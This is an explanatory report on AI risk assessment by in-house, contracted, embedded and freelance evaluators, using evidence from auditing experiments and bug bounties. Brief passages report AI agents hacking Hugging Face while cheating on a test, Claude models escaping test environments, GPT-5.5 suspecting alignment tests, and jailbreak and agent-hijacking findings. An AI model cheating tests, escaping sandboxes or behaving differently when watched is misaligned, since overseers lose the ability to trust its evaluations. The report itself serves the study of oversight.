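# Freelance and volunteer AI evaluators: incentives, independence and quality control

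## Who tests AI systems for danger, and what a better assessment would mean

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI model could do, and how likely that harm is, in order to decide whether and how to release it. Staff at the company that built the model do the core of this work. Outside organisations do some of it, usually at the company's invitation. Only a few dozen such organisations exist worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Government institutes and a few individuals also take part.

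An evaluator pool would be a group of individuals, freelance or volunteer, from which someone draws the testers for a particular assessment. Nobody has yet directly compared how well such a pool judges AI risk with how well company staff and invited organisations do. The relevant evidence comes from related areas, such as experiments on auditors, the records of bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report), public testing events and panels of forecasters.

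The question of who tests AI systems for danger became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies then promised to let outside experts look more closely.

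### What a risk assessment contains

People in the field often use "evaluation" and "assessment" interchangeably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one test or measurement, and an assessment as the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews. A full assessment of a leading model has roughly four parts.

One part of an assessment tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or planning a laboratory procedure that a weapon-maker would need. Testers try hard to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined criminal would do the same. OpenAI (2026) explains that they sometimes run the model with its safeguards lowered, so the results do not show how the public product behaves. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough.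 When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget in one hacking evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the top of the range.

Safeguard tests check whether the protections around a model work. These protections are its trained refusals, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring for misuse. Most of this testing is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. OpenAI reports that in one such exercise, the UK institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious request they tried.

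Behaviour tests are hard to interpret because a model may be able to deceive its users but never do it, or do it only when nobody seems to be watching. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo also read its written reasoning. In 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it does what its makers intend).

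Finally, someone has to combine all this and judge the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this as the developer's decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders sometimes check the reasoning. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR examined Anthropic's judgement rather than assessing the risk afresh.

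### Who does the testing now

In-house evaluation is testing by the staff of the company that built the model. The company picks and pays the testers, tells them what to test and owns what they find. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, credits companies with high expertise and low costs, but also notes a conflict of interest, because the firm that writes the test stands to gain from a good result.

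In contracted evaluation, an outside organisation chosen or invited by the developer does the testing, often using its own methods. Payment arrangements vary. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers every outside assessor payment, in cash or free use of its models, regardless of the result, and some decline it. METR, for example, takes no pay but accepts access and free tokens from the companies, according to its *Featured Research*. NPR reports that METR itself has disclosed that this support gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

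Developers have the most control over the findings. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its 2025 post, the tester's own work and the outputs of any unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. The tester may use the work for research and academic publication only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. Some agreements have OpenAI "license back" to the tester the right to use the work, which suggests that OpenAI owns it.

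An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said this would let outsiders "watch models take shape in training" and speak directly to staff, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic pays Accenture, while the nonprofits it was approaching for similar work would use their own funding. In October, six METR employees also became embedded at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit also working with Anthropic, needs approval to publish.

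OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. The terms differ for each. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will publish what it discovers, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI cannot redact Apollo's findings merely for being unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally vouches for the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to vouch, Apollo can tell readers so. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team and chooses which staff they speak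 to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Government institutes, mainly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hire their own staff with public money, so no developer controls their salaries. Their work with OpenAI still depends on voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The developer may also supply part of the test, as OpenAI did when it provided the malicious requests for the GPT-5.5 exercise. The UK institute does, however, publish evaluations under its own name.

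Individuals become evaluators in several ways. OpenAI (2025) describes a Red Teaming Network of outside experts, some of them individual specialists, and public bug bounties for security flaws. Bounty hunters decide for themselves whether to take part, but the company sets the rules on what counts, decides which reports are valid and pays only for those. Hourly contractors often find work through a labour platform, a firm that recruits freelancers and supplies them to clients. Volunteers at public testing events are unpaid, and the organisers set the tasks and collect the transcripts.

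### Why freelance does not mean independent

Freelance evaluators are not necessarily independent. The independence that matters for risk assessment is the freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the developer or funder. Consider a nurse who grades a chatbot's answers through a labour platform. If the platform's client is the developer, then the developer's staff wrote the questions and the grading scale, a confidentiality agreement probably covers everything she saw, and she gets no more work if the client is unhappy. Although she has no employer, she has about as much say over the assessment as a junior employee, and less job security.

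*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes a process in which OpenAI decides who joins the red team, which version of the model they get, what instructions they follow and usually the format of their reports. Company teams also generally set the first priorities, although the red teamers can widen them, and exploratory projects let people test as they like. OpenAI then decides which findings break its policies. The paper lists "independent assessment" among the benefits, which seems generous given how many of the steps the developer controls. The red teamers did find real problems, though, including GPT-4o unexpectedly imitating the user's voice.

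The METR researchers inside Anthropic are salaried, but they have more freedom to publish than most freelancers can expect.

An evaluator can also be independent in some ways but not others. Anthropic's stated requirements for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture does not fit that description well, since Anthropic pays it and the two run a joint business group. METR takes no money, but some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a veteran of nuclear safety assessment, told NPR that this is hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths. A pool of individual evaluators would have the same problem, since they would come from the same small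 field.

### What developers and their critics disagree about

Developers say outside assessment should complement in-house work, not replace it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and development processes, while outsiders bring different methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. Some tests are also impractical for most outsiders to run. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained them to behave as badly as possible to see how dangerous a criminal could make them. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating the work, and it changed the final procedure in response.

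Critics reply that companies should not be their own judges. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained in a speech that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument, with two reasons why in-house evaluation falls short. First, staff cannot foresee every way a system might cause harm, and a close-knit team may dismiss its own doubts. Second, the company wants to release the system, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or sign it off early.

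Both sides have something to gain, since the Forum speaks for developers and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that would get more work if outside audits became normal. Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum that audits complement internal safety work, but the two sides disagree about who should control the audits. The Forum would have developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge. They admit that this is difficult because insiders have access but lack credibility, while outsiders free of conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk.

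### Four tests of a better assessment

Whether a pool of evaluators improves an assessment depends on what "better" means. It could mean that the evaluators find more real flaws, judge more accurately how likely and how severe those flaws are, report their findings more frankly, or reach a conclusion that a decision-maker can use. An arrangement can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

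Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that will hold a million conversations about health every day. Three hundred volunteers spend a weekend trying to get dangerous medical advice out of it. They write in a dozen languages, ask about obscure drugs and pretend to be frightened parents. They find 60 different dangerous answers, including a child's dose that is far too high when the parent gives the weight in pounds. The volunteers are much better at finding flaws than the company's own team, which had found 15.

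But they were looking for failures, so their results are almost no help in estimating how often an ordinary patient would meet one. To estimate that, the company hires four doctors to grade a random sample of 2,000 realistic conversations. The doctors can estimate how common the frequent errors are, and they know which ones would kill somebody and which a pharmacist would catch. They will probably miss rare errors, though. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that it never shows up in the sample is 0.9999^2000, or about 82%. At a million conversations a day, the flaw would reach around 100 people daily.

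Judging severity is hard even for experts with time to think. When CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, its team found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. OpenAI reports that on further analysis the team combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. A simple count of flaws would have been the same before and after that analysis. First assessments can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers threw out the successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts.

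How frank the doctors can be in public depends more on their contract than on their skill. Suppose they write an excellent report, but the company must approve anything they publish. The company could then read all their findings while the public sees only a sentence saying that medical experts tested the product. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. The volunteers, who signed nothing, post all 60 transcripts online.

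On Monday, the manager deciding on the release opens those transcripts, but they don't help her choose whether to delay the launch, block questions about doses, or add a warning and go ahead. She needs to know which version of the chatbot the volunteers used, which safeguards it had, how many attempts each failure took, and whether anyone checked the medical information. OpenAI asks outside evaluators for much the same: the claim under test, the exact system, the effort spent, and the checks for misleading results. The doctors' report would give her most of that information, at least for the common errors. Three hundred volunteers will not produce it unless somebody has the job of sorting their reports and writing a conclusion.

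## Why many independent evaluators could find more, and why they could miss the same things

The three hundred volunteers in the chatbot example found more dangerous answers than the company's own team largely because there were so many of them. Suppose that one person has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, and so misses it with probability 1 − p. If n people search independently, meaning that one person's failure doesn't make the next person's any more likely, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The pool therefore finds the flaw with probability

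1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a developer can hire either one expert team, which finds a given flaw 60% of the time, or fifty freelancers, who each find it only 5% of the time. All fifty miss it with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, so at least one finds it about 92% of the time. Eighteen freelancers would match the team.

The formula has worked well in usability testing, where people look for confusing features in software. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies, and it matched the data closely. On average, each extra person had about a 31% chance of finding any given problem that nobody had found yet, though for a large office suite the figure was only 12%. Dangerous flaws in an AI model are probably harder to spot than confusing software features, so 5% seems a more reasonable guess for a freelancer.

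The pool finds 92% of flaws only if none of them requires access its members lack. Suppose that 40% of flaws show up only for someone with access that nobody in the pool has, such as the ability to run the model without its safeguards. The pool then finds 92% of the remaining 60%, or about 55% of all flaws, which is slightly less than the single team finds. Hiring more freelancers could raise that to at most 60%. The developer would do better to use both the pool and the team. If the team finds 60% of each kind of flaw, and its misses are independent of the pool's, the two together find about 82%.

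Flaws also differ in difficulty, and an average 5% chance of finding a flaw can hide this. Suppose every freelancer has access to everything, but half the flaws are fairly easy (each freelancer has a 9.9% chance of finding any given one) and half are very hard (0.1%). The average is still 5%, but fifty freelancers will find nearly all the easy flaws and only about 5% of the hard ones, or 52% of all the flaws.

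### The cost of a crowd

Suppose the model has 20 flaws, all within reach and equally hard to find. If each freelancer has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, the average freelancer finds one, and the fifty freelancers send in 50 valid reports. Many of these overlap, so together they cover about 18 different flaws. If each freelancer also sends in four invalid reports, the developer has 250 reports to sort. At half an hour per report, that takes 125 hours, or about three working weeks for one person. The expert team would have found 12 of the flaws, so the developer learns of about six more by doing this sorting.

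A fifty-first freelancer has only about a 7% chance of finding anything new, but still sends in four invalid reports. Nielsen and Landauer did a similar calculation for a medium-to-large software project, assuming that each problem found was worth $15,000 and each evaluator cost $600. Adding evaluators was worthwhile up to the sixteenth, but the return on each dollar was highest with about four. Finding a flaw that could help someone make a weapon would be worth far more than $15,000, which would justify a much larger pool.

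Evidence from bug bounties seems more favourable to large crowds. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which connects companies with bounty hunters. A programme with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many rewarded bugs, whereas the formula predicts less than twice as many. But this compares different companies, and a company with a bigger product may well attract more hunters and have more bugs for them to find. The comparison therefore doesn't show that later hunters on any one programme are as useful as earlier ones.

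Maillart and colleagues found that a bug hunter's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell quickly with each one found. They think this is because people have particular skills and ways of thinking, and can't easily change these once they have found the bugs that suit them. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new people rather than on keeping the hunters who have already done well.

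### Shared blind spots

New evaluators help only if they notice different things, and people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same missile-defence program without discussing it. They ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and if their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

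The students made some of the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Students at both universities had failures in common, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes too. Testing a program is different from writing one, but a tester who has never learned about rounding errors is unlikely to look for them.

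Evaluators who use the same AI tools are also more likely to find the same things. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The kernel project's guidance on *security bugs* now requires people to treat any bug they find with AI help as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

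Evaluators who use AI models from different companies may still miss many of the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies, so better tools could make the problem worse. AI graders have the same weakness, because they mark a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

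Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each picked an AI model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.75^20 of the applicants, or about 0.3%, would have had no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% had none. Some of these were presumably bad candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the figure doesn't measure only error. The same arithmetic applies to evaluators looking for flaws. Twenty independent evaluators who each catch a quarter of the flaws should miss almost none, but if their findings overlapped as much as those rankings did, they would miss about a fifth.

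Shared error also spoils judgements of how likely or how serious a flaw is, where a pool would normally average its members' estimates. If everyone's errors are about the same size and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then averaging n people is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people whose errors are independent. With r at 0.2, fifty evaluators are worth 4.6 independent ones. Doubling the pool to a hundred raises that to only 4.8, whereas keeping fifty people and halving the correlation raises it to 8.5. This is why a pool that is already large gains more from diversity than from headcount.

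*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for the correlation between people's errors, so 0.2 is typical. Spiro had three AI models, each from a different company and all now old, forecast 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The gap between people and models is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the actual outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, and the human range comes from other research. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

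Evaluators' opinions can overlap as much as their tools do. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed the outside organisations then testing leading models and concluded that nearly all had strong ties to the AI companies. They worried that these evaluators might give less attention to some risks, such as AI concentrating economic and political power. Recruiting more people from the same small field would not bring those risks more attention.

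If a pool already has fifty security researchers, its next recruit should probably be a pharmacist or a fraud investigator, but the newcomer still needs relevant skills. In earlier work, Nielsen found that usability specialists spotted many more problems than non-specialists, and that specialists who also knew the particular kind of interface spotted even more. Someone with a fresh perspective who is very unlikely to recognise a flaw will mostly add reports that others have to sort.

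### When an evaluator softens a report

An evaluator who finds a flaw may play it down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that evaluators who could lose business by finding risks will look less hard for them and interpret ambiguous results favourably. Some may also highlight minor problems to appear thorough without delaying the developer.

A simple model shows when this pays. Let q be the added chance that a harsh report loses the client, and F the future fees from that client. Let e be the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L the evaluator's loss if that happens. A harsh report costs the evaluator q × F on average, and a softened one costs e × L. Someone who cares only about money will therefore soften the report when

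q × F > e × L

A firm might expect $2 million in future fees from a developer and stand to lose $5 million if caught softening a report. If q is 0.3 and e is 0.05, a harsh report costs the firm $600,000 on average and a softened one $250,000, so it softens. A freelancer with the same probabilities, $40,000 in future fees and $100,000 to lose would also soften, because a harsh report costs her $12,000 on average and a softened one $5,000. Her amounts are all a fiftieth of the firm's, so her incentive to soften is proportionally the same.

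Having many clients would do more to help her be frank than having no boss. If she had ten, each worth $4,000 in future fees, a harsh report on one of them would cost her only $1,200 on average, and she would earn more by being frank. A higher chance of exposure, e, would also work, since both the firm and the freelancer become frank once it passes 12%. A pool might raise e above that level by giving the same test to two people who don't know about each other. That fails if both depend on the same client and soften their reports, which would be another case of correlated error, caused here by money.

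The most direct remedy is to have a third party assign the evaluators. The developer then can't drop a critical one, so q and the cost of a harsh report both fall close to zero. Experiments on auditors have tested a similar change. A freelancer may still be tempted to soften her report, though, because she hopes the developer will hire her one day. If a harsh report cuts her chance of a job worth an extra $150,000 by five percentage points, its expected cost to her is $7,500, which is enough to make her soften it.

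Real evaluators also care about honesty and about people a dangerous AI model could hurt, so many will be frank even when it costs them money. The theoretical model is more useful for identifying which arrangements make honesty harder than for predicting what any one person will do.

### Paying for flaws, and for finding none

Paying for each flaw gives testers a strong reason to report problems, at least if the payment doesn't depend on how welcome the report is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes such payments in its plan for how a developer could show that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. The hypothetical developer pays bounty hunters only when they get the model to fulfil a harmful request, and pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for getting past more of the safeguards.

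But a developer also needs to know when a thorough search has found nothing, and a bounty doesn't pay for that. Someone who spends 40 hours attacking a model without success earns nothing for the time or for writing it up, so she probably doesn't tell anyone. The developer then can't distinguish her from someone who never tried.

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is an even chance that a particular serious flaw exists, and that each tester would have a 5% chance of finding it if it did. If fifty people search properly and find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists drops to about 7%. If only ten people search and find nothing, it is still about 37%.

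Bounties also become less attractive to testers as a model gets safer. A $10,000 reward with a 5% chance of success is worth $500 to a tester on average. If better safeguards cut that chance to 0.5%, the same search is worth $50, and most people will spend their time on something else. Maillart and colleagues found a similar pattern on HackerOne, where rewards rose for a hunter's later bugs in a programme, but not by enough to make up for the falling odds of finding them. They also found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones launched.

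A flat wage pays testers for searching, whether or not they find anything. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer record how many harmful requests each tester gets through and how many hours they spend trying, so a tester who gets none through in 100 hours still provides evidence. Because a flat wage lets testers put in little effort, the proposal also has the developer pay a bonus and drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. How much to trust a failed search also depends on an estimate of how many flaws the testers missed.

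Volunteers don't lose money by finding nothing, but they can choose what to work on, and some of the most useful tests are very dull. For example, testers need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations, nearly all of them harmless, to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears once in 10,000. They then have to start again when the developer changes the model. Clymer and colleagues worry that even a paid red team will get bored and stop looking for new attacks. Splitting the reading among 50 volunteers would still leave each with 600 transcripts, and people who signed up to trick a chatbot seem even less likely to finish them.

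Letting people choose their own tests can leave large gaps. Suppose fifty volunteers could either try to trick a model into breaking its rules or check its routine answers for rare mistakes, and each has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw in the area they pick. If 45 try to trick the model and five check routine answers, they would find about 90% of the flaws in the first area and 23% in the second. An even split would find about 72% in both, but someone would have to persuade twenty volunteers to switch from the work they chose.

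## Experiments on auditors who are chosen and paid by those they audit

An evaluator who softens her reports to keep a client should become more honest once the client no longer chooses or pays her. Nobody has yet tested this with AI evaluators, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested it with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The changes they tested cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

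### What factories got for their money

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, the factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and send their report to the factory and the regulator. The written rules seem strict. Audit teams need science or engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

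Judging by the prices, many auditors probably weren't doing the measurements. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Factories paid 24,000 on average, and people on both sides of the market told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000.

The researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, without warning, to find out what factories really emitted. Auditors in the ordinary system had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but only 41% were according to the new measurements. Some 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the new measurements. The auditors had probably made up many of their numbers. Some factories were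 much cleaner than their audits showed, so the auditors seem to have been saving themselves work as well as pleasing their clients. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a reformed system and left the rest as they were. In the reformed system, each factory had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor found, which was enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit. The engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that their readings might be checked,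 but not when.

In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, judged by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Under the reform, about 5% of readings falsely showed compliance, compared with 29% under the ordinary system. Some auditors still cheated. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, while 14% of the colleges' did. Several firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories where it had been assigned than at those that had hired it, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

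About six months after the last audits, pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary group. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst cases. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group account for much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

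### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package of reforms, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even if a central pool paid them a flat fee. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor might still invent the results. Without any checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no more work than before, or take a bribe from the factory. In the frank-reporting model, random assignment reduces what an auditor loses by filing a harsh report, while re-measurement makes a soft report riskier, so either could produce the same result.

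When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise when it started, so something else could have changed that year. There is also tentative evidence that checks alone improve accuracy. Audit firms working under the ordinary system, where auditors hadn't expected any checks, reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-measured one of their clients.

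Higher pay alone was probably not the cause. The flat fee was 21,000 rupees above the market price, but travelling to the factory and measuring properly cost about 26,000 more than skipping the work. If an evaluator pool copied only one part of the reform, such as paying through a central fund, the effect might therefore be well below 80%.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings presumably knew they were doing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most biased auditing is not deliberate but results from a gradual process they call "moral seduction". An auditor might let a borderline accounting practice pass one year, then feel bound to defend that decision when the client goes slightly further the next. In the third year she might approve something that clearly breaks the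 rules, because objecting would mean admitting her earlier mistakes, and by the fourth she and the client might be covering it up together.

If this is right, threatening auditors with prison won't help much, because people don't try to correct a bias they don't think they have. Making them disclose conflicts of interest may not help either. In a 2002 article that Martin summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors can't adjust properly for a disclosed conflict, and that disclosing it could make the auditor more biased.

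The best direct test on professionals is Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). They gave 139 auditors from one of the four biggest US accounting firms five invented cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. No real client or money was involved, so imagining a different employer seems to have been enough to change their judgement. They were also on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron. But the evidence is not strong, because when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference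 between the two groups was not statistically significant.

A second experiment tested whether money could remove the bias. The 112 participants were in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients and then privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Agents on a flat fee were biased too, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and agents whose pay depended on the sale price or on the client's goodwill. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

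A flat fee may therefore not make an evaluator impartial if she still thinks of the developer as her client. But these agents had a stronger reason to take sides than most evaluators do, because their job was to help one party negotiate. The bonus was also small, whereas in Gujarat, where people's livelihoods were at stake, changing the incentives had a large effect.

Bias may be worse when an auditor only has to approve someone else's figures. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to accept a biased proposal than to make one themselves. Outside reviewers of a developer's safety argument, such as METR when it reviewed Anthropic's, are in much the same position. Having reviewers write down their own estimate first may not reduce this bias. In the 2010 experiment with professional auditors, half were asked for their own valuation before being asked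 whether they approved the company's, and this made no detectable difference.

In 2006 a critic named Nelson argued that this research did not yet justify reform, and favored trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier. Nelson had a point about the data, since Moore, Tetlock and colleagues admitted that there was only indirect evidence on whether a client's power to hire and fire makes audits worse. The Gujarat trial, published seven years later, supplied some of the missing evidence, although it studied pollution audits rather than financial ones.

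### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how likely their securities were to default. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, investors relied on them, and the ratings and the securities collapsed along with house prices.

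That history alone doesn't prove that the payments caused the high ratings, because the agencies could have honestly misjudged the housing market. Comparing different agencies' ratings of the same companies helps separate the two explanations. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, looked at companies rated both by an agency that the companies paid and by one that investors paid. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which honest mistakes about the economy wouldn't easily explain.

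Griffin and Tang (2011) found a similar split inside a single agency. The team that monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. An organisation's overall reputation may therefore be a poor guide to how frank a particular team is. However, neither comparison used random assignment, and agencies that investors pay can have their own biases.

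### Who does the inspecting

The people on an inspection team also affect what it reports, although these effects seem much smaller. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 inspections of factories that supply big brands. Inspectors from one large auditing company looked for violations such as child labour and locked fire exits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, and reported an average of 6.5 per visit.

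When the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand, inspectors reported about 8% fewer violations. This effect is far smaller than the one in Gujarat, perhaps because the brand nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay. A factory that paid usually hadn't shopped around for a lenient inspector.

Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. Short and colleagues adjusted for how many times each factory had been inspected, because factories tend to fix problems between visits. Returning inspectors may look for the same things as last time, or they may have become friendly with the managers.

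Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each extra course in auditing skills that their best-trained member had taken, but having a member with a graduate degree made no clear difference. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year of experience added fewer. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more.

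Short and colleagues compared visits to the same factory over time, so differences between factories don't explain these results. But unlike in Gujarat, nobody re-measured anything, so a team that reports more violations may be better at finding them or just stricter about writing them down.

### What carries over to AI

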